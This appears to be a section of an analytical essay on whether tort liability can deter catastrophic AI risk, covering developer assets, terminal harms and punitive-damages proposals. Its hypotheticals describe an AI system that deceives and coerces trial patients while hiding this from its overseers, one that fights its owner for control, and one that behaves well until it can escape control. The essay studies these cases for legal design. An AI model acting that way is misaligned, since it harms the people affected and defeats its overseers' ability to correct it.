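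The most direct evidence that firms become judgment-proof comes from tracking individual assets as they change hands. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) does this for American oil and gas wells. Wells near the end of their lives earn little but must still be plugged at the owner's expense, so an owner with substantial assets gains by selling them to one that may never pay. The study finds that low-revenue wells change hands especially often and are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. Transferred wells continue to produce about as much as similar wells that kept the same owner, but their new owners are less likely to plug them.

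A small firm might buy an old well for good reasons, such as being able to run it more cheaply, but that would not by itself explain why so many of these wells stay unplugged. The transfers also went in the opposite direction from those in Texas after the bond rule, when wells moved from small firms to larger ones. Together the two studies suggest that liability rules affect who ends up owning a hazard, as well as how carefully the owner manages it.

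The *Bestfoods* study has some similar evidence. After the ruling, protected subsidiaries became about 1 percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, compared with an average of 4.3 per cent. Parents may have left less money in these subsidiaries because a subsidiary's insolvency now cost the group less. But higher pollution could also have damaged the subsidiaries' finances, and Akey and Appel could not detect an increase in closures.

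In practice the two effects reinforce each other. A large company moves a hazard into a firm with few assets, and the lack of assets leads that firm to take less care. Raising damages has little effect on a firm that already cannot pay, but it gives a solvent firm a stronger reason to move the hazard elsewhere.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

These studies cover harms that happen often enough to count, such as leaking wells, contaminated land and chemical spills, and none of them covers a catastrophe. Chemical spills injured an average of 13 people per state per year in Alberini and Austin's data, and the average Superfund clean-up cost $43 million. The largest claims that Akey and Appel mention were for a few billion dollars, including one of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, which filed for bankruptcy and paid only a fraction of it. The harm in the previous section's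 running example was a thousand times larger than these claims.

A Texas driller with revenue of $50,000 a year also has little in common with a frontier developer, except that either could cause more harm than it could pay for. In the model, the same reasoning applies to both. I think that is a reasonable extrapolation, but it rests on theory, not on anything these studies measured. The managers of a large company might fear a catastrophe in a way that a driller does not fear an unplugged well.

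The *Bestfoods* evidence transfers best, because it concerns substantial companies as well as small ones. Pollution rose by about 17 per cent among subsidiaries of publicly traded parents, well above the average for the whole sample. The increase was concentrated among those whose parents were close to financial distress, already had environmental liabilities, or had executives whose pay rose most with the volatility of the share price. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, since the groups differ in other ways, but they give some reason to doubt that size and professional management make a company indifferent to protection from liability. Investors also seem to have valued this protection. Shares in the most exposed parents gained roughly 1 per cent relative to others around the court hearing, although they did not move when the decision came out.

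It is less clear whether AI developers would follow the Kepone pattern, because a firm with almost no money can run a small pesticide plant or an old well but cannot train a frontier model. It could, however, run a risky product built on another firm's model. The evidence from oil and chemicals suggests that the pattern is more likely where firms can easily separate the hazardous part of the work from the rest.

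None of these studies tests the prediction that matters most for catastrophic risk, which is that a firm already unable to pay for the harm it might cause takes no extra care as that harm grows. They vary how much of a firm's money claimants can reach, or which liability rule applies, but none varies the size of the worst possible accident while holding the firm's assets fixed.

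## How much harm could an AI developer pay for?

The richest AI developers could pay for any accident covered in the oil and chemical studies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could probably have paid about $200 billion in late 2026. That would compensate for roughly 15,000 deaths at the value American regulators put on a life, while a small start-up might be unable to pay for ten.

### Anthropic's cash and commitments

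Anthropic had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public, and it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports from the filing that the company had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June. The balance was almost the same at the end of September.

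The listing went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A group of chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Adding both sums to the September balance gives about $237 billion, not counting what the company earned or spent in the autumn.

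Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than this. A 2 November amendment to its October filing put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that another $150 billion to $175 billion could fall due under agreements without fixed amounts. Most of this is not yet debt, because Anthropic pays as its suppliers deliver computing capacity, in some cases into the 2040s. It can cancel some contracts, including one with SpaceX, but must pay for many of the others whether or not it uses the computers.

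Of the total, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Paying that would reduce the $237 billion to about $167 billion, although new revenue would replace some of the money spent. The $200 billion firm in the running example is therefore a reasonable stand-in for Anthropic.

The commitments could also reduce what accident victims collect. If an accident ended Anthropic's sales, the company could not honor its contracts, and its suppliers would claim for their losses. Accident victims and ordinary suppliers usually rank equally in an American bankruptcy, so each would receive the same fraction of what it is owed. Suppose the company has $200 billion left, victims claim $100 billion, and suppliers claim $300 billion after reselling what capacity they can. Each claim is paid at half its value, so the victims get $50 billion, even though the company had enough to pay them in full. If the victims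 claimed $5 trillion instead, the suppliers' claims would be relatively small, and the victims would get about $189 billion of the $200 billion.

### Why market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect

According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the issue price of $83 a share, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. By 3 December its market value was about $1.63 trillion, eight times the estimate of its reachable assets.

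That value depends mostly on expected future profits, which a serious accident would reduce just as the claims arrived. The share price is unstable even without an accident. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell from $115.10 on their first day to $73.85 six days later, a drop of more than a third.

A company can raise money by selling new shares or borrowing, but investors won't provide more than the remaining business is worth. Excluding its cash, Anthropic's business was worth about $1.4 trillion in early December. If an accident destroyed three-quarters of that value, the company could raise at most about $350 billion. Together with its $200 billion in cash, it could pay up to $550 billion, about a third of its market value before the accident. If governments ordered it to switch off its models, it might be unable to raise any money.

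Some creditors also collect before accident victims do. A secured creditor has a legal claim to particular assets, such as buildings or machines, and is paid first from their value. Leased equipment never belongs to the company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic leases some of its specialised AI chips for five years at a time. In June 2026, the investor newsletter Augment Pulse cited reports of a planned deal in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Accident victims could not ordinarily seize those chips. Companies make such deals to raise money cheaply, and nothing suggests that this one was meant to avoid liability.

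Market value is more useful for judging deterrence, because shareholders could lose all of it. In the running example, the firm with $200 billion spends $1 billion a year on care, and the yearly cost to society is $51 billion. A firm whose owners have $1.63 trillion at stake spends $4.7 billion a year on care, which lowers the yearly cost to society to about $22 billion, close to the minimum of $19 billion.

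Liability might give a company as valuable as Anthropic a fairly good incentive to prevent a $5 trillion accident, if the invented formula for the accident probability is roughly right and the owners expect to lose everything if the accident happens. Liability works much less well if the possible harm is $50 trillion. The cost to society is then about $180 billion a year, compared with a minimum of $62 billion.

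### OpenAI and the large technology groups

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is privately held and publishes no accounts. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026 after it raised $122 billion, according to the website Your AI Reference. If OpenAI still had most of the $122 billion, its reachable assets would be similar in scale to Anthropic's, but it may have spent or committed much of it. The German investor article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion, and that its sales in late November were almost 20 per cent below its own target.

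At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). But Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which had less cash, have large software, shopping and advertising businesses that could keep earning after an AI accident. They could borrow against those earnings or pay a large judgment over many years, while Anthropic's revenue depends almost entirely on the product that would have caused the harm.

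The $1 trillion of reachable assets listed for a large technology group in the table below is a deliberately generous assumption. The true amount would depend on the accident. For example, Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic shares, valued at their issue price, and those shares would lose much of their value if an accident turned customers or governments against AI in general. A group might also run its AI work through a subsidiary, and company law, including the *Bestfoods* ruling, usually keeps claimants from reaching the parent's assets.

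Insurance could add to all these sums, but Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Converting deaths into money

American agencies put a money value on deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They call it the value of a statistical life and derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The table is based on that value, which the US Department of Transportation used for 2024.

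The table gives the share of the harm that each developer could pay, leaving out insurance and the claims of other creditors.

| Harm | In money | Start-up with $100 million | Developer with $200 billion | Technology group with $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 deaths, or equivalent damage | $1 billion | 10% | All | All |
| 1,000 deaths | $13.7 billion | 0.7% | All | All |
| 10,000 deaths | $137 billion | 0.07% | All | All |
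| 100,000 deaths | $1.37 trillion | 0.007% | 15% | 73% |
| 1 million deaths | $13.7 trillion | 0.0007% | 1.5% | 7% |
| **Most deaths it could pay for** | | **7** | **About 14,600** | **About 73,000** |

A company like Anthropic could easily pay a $1 billion claim. It has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors and, according to Econofact, paid part of it from its own funds. The full settlement is little more than 1 per cent of the cash it held in September 2026.

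The developer with $200 billion becomes judgment-proof somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would move the threshold by the same factor. An error of that size hardly matters for the largest accidents, because a developer with $400 billion could still pay only 3 per cent of the harm from a million deaths. Even Anthropic's entire market value in early December would cover only about 119,000 deaths, while the $5 trillion accident in the running example corresponds to about 365,000.

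An accident could exceed these limits without killing anyone. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) cites World Bank figures that put world output at $118 trillion last year. A computer failure or cyberattack that cost 0.2 per cent of a year's output would cause $236 billion of harm. That is more than Anthropic could comfortably pay, although courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses.

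Courts would probably award less for each death than the official value. In most American states, wrongful-death law mainly compensates survivors for lost income and companionship, not for the victim's own loss of life. If awards averaged $2 million, the developer with $200 billion could pay for 100,000 deaths instead of 14,600. Lower awards would not make liability a better deterrent, because the developer would pay for only about a seventh of the harm even when it could afford to pay for all of it.

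The table stops at a million deaths because the calculation assumes that survivors and courts remain to demand payment, which would not be true after human extinction.

### Developers with much less to lose

The harm a start-up could cause with a product built on another developer's model depends on what the model can do and how many people use it, not on how much money the start-up has. In the running example, a firm that small spends nothing on care. Real start-ups have other reasons to be careful, such as keeping customers and protecting their founders' reputations.

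A company that a larger developer spins off can also have too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, much as Life Sciences did in the Kepone case. Claimants can reach only what the parent gave it and what it has earned or raised since, whether or not the parent meant to avoid liability.

Publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, range from large technology groups to start-ups and university laboratories. A publisher may earn nothing from most downloads, in which case wider use increases the possible harm without increasing the publisher's assets. It cannot switch off other people's copies if it discovers a dangerous fault, so it has to take most of its precautions before release. Claimants may also find it hard to collect from a publisher that keeps all its assets in another country.

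### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, a start-up whose users create chatbots and talk to them, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over harm to children. Two former Google employees founded it in 2021, and it was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*. In 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders.

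Later that year, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google and Google's parent company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had told Character.AI's chatbots about his suicidal thoughts, and that the company had failed to alert her or offer him help. Other families brought similar cases. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these cases in early 2026. State governments also sued. Kentucky alleged that the chatbots led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania alleged that one had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Character.AI said that it took safety seriously, and it placed new limits on use by minors.

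In its court papers, the company reported assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each. At the official value of a life, those assets would cover four to seven deaths if no other creditor had a claim. The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and Mint reports that it attributed the losses to the cost of computing power and AI specialists. At that rate, a company would use up $100 million in about a year, less time than many lawsuits take to reach a verdict.

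Monthly losses on that scale could have ended the business even without any legal claims, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The case shows how little may be left for claimants, even when the harm is far smaller than a catastrophe and investors once valued the company at $1 billion. It does not establish that having few assets made Character.AI careless.

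Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property, though rival bidders could try to beat the offer. Disney had already hired Character.AI's former chief executive and several of its technical staff. Character.AI expected to complete a sale by late November or early December, and said it would close the platform if it found no buyer to run it.

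The company hopes to settle the remaining claims together in the bankruptcy court. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company, and the claimants must seek a share of whatever the sale brings in. States can usually continue cases meant to protect the public, but they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy. Families who have settled but not yet been paid would ordinarily have to wait with the other unsecured creditors. The halt does not normally protect other defendants, so a claimant may still be able to pursue a richer partner such as Google.

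## What if the worst outcome leaves no one to collect damages?

A developer that cannot pay all the damages still pays some of them. In the running example, the prospect of losing its $200 billion makes the firm spend $1 billion a year on care. After human extinction, the firm would pay nothing, however rich it had been, because nobody would be left to sue it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil groups together as uninsurable risks three kinds of harm for which victims could not collect full damages: extinction, a disruption so severe that the legal system stops working, and a loss so large that it bankrupts the developer. But a bankrupt developer has paid part of the damages, and a richer one would have paid more. Extinction and legal collapse are terminal harms, meaning that nobody can collect anything afterwards, however rich the developer is.

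### Why terminal harm adds nothing to expected liability

According to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, liability deters a firm only if someone takes it to court and proves its responsibility, and the firm then pays appropriate damages. A judgment-proof firm loses in court but cannot pay. A "disappearing defendant" never has to pay, even if it has plenty of money. It need not have fled, since victims may fall ill only years later, miss the deadline for suing, fail to prove the cause, or decide that a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover.

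Terminal harm is the extreme case of a disappearing defendant. Collecting damages requires a surviving claimant, a court that can enforce its orders and a defendant with assets. The table shows which of these would remain after different kinds of accidents, and what the firm with $200 billion would pay.

| Outcome | Claimants | Working courts | Defendant with assets | Damages paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
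| $100 billion accident | Yes | Yes | Yes | $100 billion |
| $5 trillion accident | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too few | $200 billion |
| Social collapse | Some | No | Perhaps | Nothing |
| Permanent loss of control over AI | Some | None that can enforce an order | Perhaps | Nothing |
| Human extinction | No | No | No | Nothing |

Loss of control here means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. One reader of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's online summary of his proposal, worried that whoever caused a disaster might gain control of the future before the courts could decide such a large and complicated case.

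Suppose a firm spends *x* on precautions against two kinds of accident: an ordinary one with harm *H* and probability *p(x)*, and a terminal one, which would leave no one to collect damages, with harm *T* and probability *q(x)*. The expected cost to society is *x + p(x)H + q(x)T*. Under strict liability, the firm's own expected cost is *x + p(x)min(H, y)*, where *y* is its reachable assets, leaving aside for now what the firm would lose in a terminal accident. Neither *T* nor *q(x)* appears in that sum, so a more harmful or more likely terminal accident would not increase the firm's expected liability.

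Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use *a* for the chance that an injurer has to pay, so a rich firm minimizes *x + ap(x)H*. In the running example, such a firm still spends 1 on care if *a* is 4 per cent, but nothing once *a* falls to 1 per cent. Courts can in principle make up for the missing payments by raising the damages, as long as *a* is above zero. If only one accident in 25 leads to a payment, a court can charge 25 times the harm. The model assumes that *a* is always above zero, but after a terminal harm it is zero, and no multiple of the harm produces a payment.

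Some harms short of extinction also have an *a* close to zero. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that the law shields many governments from lawsuits, so liability would lose much of its force if a state took over the leading AI companies. He also doubts that anyone could successfully sue over AI-generated misinformation or interference in elections. A legislature could try to solve these problems by giving victims new rights to sue, but that wouldn't work for extinction because no one would be left to use them.

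The same is true of proposals to find more money. When a reader suggested that programmers and operators share the developer's liability, Weil replied that this would increase the largest harm they could pay for less than tenfold, and would not help if no one were alive to sue.

### Would developers be careful to save themselves?

The people who run AI companies would also die if humanity went extinct, so they already have a reason to prevent it. Weil accepts this in the AXRP interview but argues that a developer's own destruction is a much smaller loss than the deaths of eight billion people and the end of all future civilization.

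Suppose a terminal accident would destroy the firm's $200 billion. Even without liability, the firm's expected cost is *x + 200p(x)*, the same as when it faces an ordinary judgment too large to pay, so it again spends 1 on care. Adding strict liability doesn't change this, because the accident would destroy any assets a court could take. For the ordinary $5 trillion accident, by contrast, liability raises the firm's care from 0 to 1.

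The best level of care depends on what extinction would cost. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, put that cost at no less than $600 trillion in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to Jonathan Wiener's 2005 review of the book, Posner multiplied $50,000 per life by 12 billion people, the 6 billion then alive and an arbitrary 6 billion of their descendants. He chose a very low value per life to show that precautions would be worthwhile even then. At the $7 million per life that the American government used in assessing health regulations, the lives of the people then alive would alone be worth $42 quadrillion.

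The firm's $200 billion is one three-thousandth of Posner's minimum of $600 trillion. If the harm is $600 trillion and the accident probability follows the original formula, the best level of care costs about $109 billion a year, while the firm spends $1 billion. Even at the best level of care, the activity would cost society about $218 billion a year in care and expected harm, so it isn't worth doing for a smaller benefit.

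Assuming a larger private stake does not close this gap. If the managers also count their own lives and those of 10,000 employees and relatives, at the official value of $13.7 million each, they have another $137 billion to lose, and the firm's care rises to about 1.6. Even a stake equal to Anthropic's whole market value raises care only to 4.7.

The same gap exists for an individual. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is a loss of $1,370 to someone who values her own life at the official rate, and a modest bonus would make up for it. To humanity it is an expected loss of $60 billion, again at Posner's minimum. The official value applies only to very small risks, though, and many people would refuse a 10 per cent chance of death at any salary. Self-preservation therefore protects better against dangers that developers think likely than against those they think remote.

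Developers may also care about other people. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This concern could make developers far more careful than these calculations suggest, but it does not depend on liability.

Competition weakens the self-preservation motive in a way it does not weaken ordinary liability. A firm pays damages only for accidents that its own system helps to cause, so it can avoid paying by holding back, whatever its rivals do. But extinction would kill everyone no matter which firm caused it, so if a rival would run the same risk in its place, a developer that holds back gives up the profit and is no safer.

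Suppose moving faster raises a developer's chance of winning a $1 trillion market by 5 percentage points, an expected gain of $50 billion, but also raises the chance of extinction by 1 point. If the developer has $337 billion to lose, counting the 10,000 lives, its expected loss from the extra risk is only about $3.4 billion. It therefore moves faster, even though the expected loss to humanity is at least $6 trillion. Weil also lists winner-take-all races among the problems that liability may not fully solve.

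Investors are unlikely to restrain the developer either. Extinction would wipe out an investor's shares in a carmaker as completely as her shares in an AI company, so she cannot protect herself by selling the AI shares and buying the carmaker's. The AI company's share price would fall if investors expected a large, collectable claim for damages, but it need not fall when the company increases the risk of extinction.

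A firm also acts on its own estimate of the risk. The firm with $337 billion to lose will spend nothing on care if it thinks the risk is at most a seventh of its true size. Weil says in the AXRP interview that people who think about AI safety disagree deeply about how likely a catastrophe is. If several companies could build the same dangerous system, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, even if most of the others think the system is too dangerous.

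Ordinary accidents gradually correct such mistakes, because a firm that underestimates its risk keeps having to pay damages, but nobody can learn from extinction. Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that this is the best reason to take precautions against rare catastrophes. He thinks people neglect these risks partly because no example comes readily to mind and partly because very large numbers of deaths numb them. But his review of Posner's book mentions research in which people exaggerated rare and dreaded risks, so developers could err in either direction.

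### Irreversible harm that leaves the courts working

Some harms are permanent even when claimants, courts and the developer all survive. Any loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can undo the past. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) distinguishes two more specific meanings. A loss may be unique, so that nothing can replace it, or a decision may limit what people can choose later.

Damages cannot make up for a unique loss, such as the death of a child or the extinction of a species, but they may still deter firms from causing one. A solvent firm will take the right amount of care if it expects to pay a sum that reflects how much the loss matters, whether or not the money consoles anyone.

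The sum is hard to choose. Wiener objects that Posner's figures for extinction leave out the special value of humanity's continued existence, and he quotes the economist Michael Toman, who called efforts to price all of nature's services a "serious underestimate of infinity". An infinite price would be no better. Wiener observes that if the end of all life counts as an infinite loss, even a minute chance of it has an infinite expected loss, which makes it nearly impossible to decide which dangers deserve attention first.

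The loss of flexibility matters most when nobody yet knows how dangerous something is. In such cases, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators pay for an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later, and take special precautions against the worst case when it could be catastrophic. Delaying the release of an open-weight model would preserve such an option.

Suppose a developer's earnings from a model equal the model's benefit to society, before counting any harm. Releasing the model now would earn $60 billion but carry a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Waiting a year would reduce the earnings to $40 billion but reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the developer would not release it if it were. Releasing it now has an expected value to society of minus $40 billion, because the expected harm is $100 billion. Waiting has an expected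 value of $36 billion, because there is a 90 per cent chance of earning $40 billion.

A developer that had to pay for all the harm would therefore wait. One that can lose only $200 billion would lose $20 billion on average by releasing immediately, which leaves it a gain of $40 billion. That is more than it would get by waiting, so it releases the model at once. Limited assets also lead a developer to give up the chance to learn more.

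Half of Posner's $600 trillion stands for descendants who would never be born and so could never sue. If a disaster killed a third of humanity but left the courts intact, survivors could claim for the dead, but nobody could claim for the children and grandchildren the dead would have had. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life is a loss. If it is, liability alone gives a developer no financial reason to take it into account.

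People born later can also be harmed, for example by contaminated land, and they may have a valid claim but nobody to collect from. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that an injurer may become insolvent before the harm is apparent, and that most American states let creditors pursue the former shareholders of a dissolved company, but only for a brief time. If the firm in the running example has a 40 per cent chance of still being able to pay when the harm appears, its spending on care falls from 1 to about 0.26.

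The deadline for suing does not always run out while damage stays hidden. The Superfund law's three-year limit on claims for damage to natural resources, for example, starts no earlier than the discovery of the loss. But the longer the damage stays hidden, the harder it becomes to prove who caused it.

### When liability still reduces the risk of extinction

A harm that leaves no one to collect damages adds nothing to a developer's expected liability. Liability can still make such a harm less likely, because the steps a developer takes to prevent smaller accidents, for which it would have to pay, may also reduce the risk of extinction.

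Suppose the same weakness in a developer's safeguards could cause either a $100 billion accident, with a yearly probability of *0.09/(1 + x)*, or a terminal one, with a yearly probability of *0.001/(1 + x)*, where *x* is yearly spending on care in billions of dollars. If the firm ignores its own survival, it minimizes *x + 9/(1 + x)* and so spends $2 billion. This cuts the yearly chance of the terminal accident from 0.1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, even though the firm gives that accident no weight. But this is still far too little care. If the terminal accident is valued at Posner's minimum, the best level of spending is about $24 billion, which would cut the chance to about 0.004 per cent.

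Liability for smaller harms can reduce the risk of a catastrophe only if some precautions work against both. Stronger protection against theft of a model might prevent both large frauds and a biological attack. But a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice would do nothing about a system that behaves well until it can escape human control. Liability gives the developer much more reason to install the filter than to check for that hidden fault.

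Strict liability may even discourage developers from looking for dangers that could leave no one to collect damages. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits makes developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks, although society relies heavily on them to do both. If a developer discovers such a danger, claimants could use the discovery as evidence against it after a smaller accident. Removing the danger saves the developer nothing in damages for the worst outcome, because it would never have paid them.

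Weil concedes that liability would give developers too little incentive to reduce an uninsurable risk that is unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. In a reply to one reader, he added that he was not sure any politically viable policy would significantly reduce such risks. Courts can announce a rule only by deciding a case. If AI systems become much more capable very suddenly, Weil writes, early lawsuits will not finish in time to make developers expect liability. This is one reason he wants legislatures to act in advance. If smaller accidents do come first, he would have courts charge the developer for the larger danger at that point, while claimants can still sue and the company still exists to pay.

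## Can punitive damages for smaller accidents make up the difference?

Some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil proposes charging the developer before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller accident in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would order the developer to compensate the victims and pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

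Weil illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and they sue for $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A developer that expects such awards has a reason to reduce the larger risk before it deploys a system.

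### How the court would set the award

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that each plaintiff would receive:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

| Term | Meaning | In the drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct | $2 billion |
| *CP* | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $100,000 |
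| *CT* | Total expected compensable harm from the same conduct | $10 million |
| *EP* | How far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk | The same for every patient |
| *EA* | The average of *EP* over all the compensable harms | Equal to *EP* |

*N* is the sum of the expected harms from all the catastrophes the developer risked. In the AXRP interview, Weil mentions a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk comes to $1.37 billion at the official value of a life, and the second comes to $0.6 billion at Posner's minimum, so *N* would again be about $2 billion.

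*EP* and *EA* are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, *EP* is 0.2. Suppose the system in the drug trial also gave 100 other patients the wrong dose because of an ordinary arithmetic error, causing another $10 million of harm. The elasticity is 1 for preventing the deception and 0.2 for preventing the dosing errors, so the average, *EA*, is 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive about $16.7 million in punitive damages, and each wrongly dosed patient about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion. A developer that fixed only the arithmetic would save the $10 million in compensation but little of the punitive damages, because most of the punitive damages for the dosing errors would go to the deceived patients instead.

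Weil expects *CT* to be fairly easy to estimate. The developer will presumably withdraw the system once it has misbehaved, and the court can then add up the harm it did. But using that total charges the developer in full only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the trial had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the developer would pay the $2 billion one time in ten, which is $200 million on average for a risk worth ten times as much. To charge the full amount, the court would have to replace the $10 million of actual harm with the compensable harm the developer could have expected beforehand, which is $1 million. The punitive damages would then come to $20 billion. The court therefore has to estimate the likelihood of both the smaller accident and the catastrophe.

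### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists already had a reason to raise damages when injurers often avoid paying. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If victims can trace a factory's pollution to its source only one time in four, the factory would pay four times the harm when they succeed, and three-quarters of that payment would be punitive damages.

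That factory pays for harm it caused, whereas Weil would make a developer pay for a catastrophe that never happened. He acknowledges that no precedent bases punitive damages on unrealized risks. He needs this extension because nobody could collect damages for a terminal harm, however large the multiple.

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI system improves itself very rapidly, its values change without its owners noticing, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than many other people were. He thought the scenario was so specific that there should be many near misses for every complete disaster, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Heavy liability for near misses would give owners a reason to prevent the disaster, and would cost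 little if the danger turned out to be small.

Hanson's formula for the total damages is *D = (M + H) × Fᵏ*, where *H* is the harm to the victims and *k* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to it. Lawmakers would choose *M*, which must be above zero, and *F*, which must be above one. The eight signs are:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It had a wide range of tasks.
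- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

If lawmakers set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 5, and two of the signs contributed to the harm in the drug trial, the developer would owe $500 million. If the jury also found that the owner had monitored the system negligently, the developer would owe $2.5 billion.

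Weil says in the AXRP interview that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it gives every sign the same weight, and many of the signs are matters of degree, such as whether a system is self-improving. He would accept a simpler formula than his own if someone found one that tracked the risk well, and a legislature could then write it into a statute. Jurors wouldn't have to estimate the chance of extinction under Hanson's formula, but lawmakers would need at least a rough estimate to choose sensible values of *M* and *F*.

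Hanson and Weil both see a problem with giving all the punitive damages to the plaintiffs. Hanson later added that most of the money should go to a much more diffuse recipient, and Weil considers putting some into a fund for AI safety.

### How many warnings the scheme needs

A punitive award works only if the developer can pay it, so the scheme still faces the judgment-proof problem unless it divides the charge among enough smaller accidents. The firm in the running example has $200 billion and could cause a $5 trillion accident, which would leave $4.8 trillion unpaid. A warning incident is a smaller accident that reveals the same fault. If there are 20 warning incidents for every catastrophe, each award must be $240 billion, which is more than the firm has. If there are 200, each award is $24 billion, which the firm can pay. The firm can pay each award in full if there are at least 24 warning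 incidents per catastrophe.

The table shows how much the firm would spend on precautions, in billions of dollars a year, if the same precautions reduced warning incidents and catastrophes by the same proportion. The calculation leaves out compensation for the warning incidents themselves.

| Warning incidents per catastrophe | Award needed | Award the firm can pay | Firm's care | Expected cost to society |
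|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 200 | 2.5 | 31 |
| 10 | 480 | 200 | 5.6 | 21 |
| 20 | 240 | 200 | 8.2 | 19.1 |
| 200 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 19 |

The scheme therefore weakens gradually as warnings become rarer. With 20 warnings per catastrophe, the firm can't pay the whole award, but it faces losing everything 20 times as often, so it still takes close to the best level of care, which is 9. With two warnings per catastrophe, it takes less than a third of the care it should.

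The larger the harm, the more warnings there must be for punitive damages to cover it. Weil estimates that 1,000 warnings per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that ten would be too few for the most extreme risks. If extinction is valued at Posner's minimum of $600 trillion, the firm with $200 billion could pay the necessary awards only if there were at least 3,000 warnings for every extinction.

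In the AXRP interview, however, Weil says the scheme doesn't need thousands of warnings. The two statements are compatible because the scheme depends on the ratio of warnings to catastrophes. If a system has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, 3,000 warnings per extinction means only a 0.3 per cent chance of one warning. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the same ratio means three expected warnings at $200 billion each, and the firm could pay for only one. So the scheme can handle an enormous harm if the harm is unlikely enough, but it can't make any firm pay for an expected harm larger than its assets.

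### Catastrophes that give no warning

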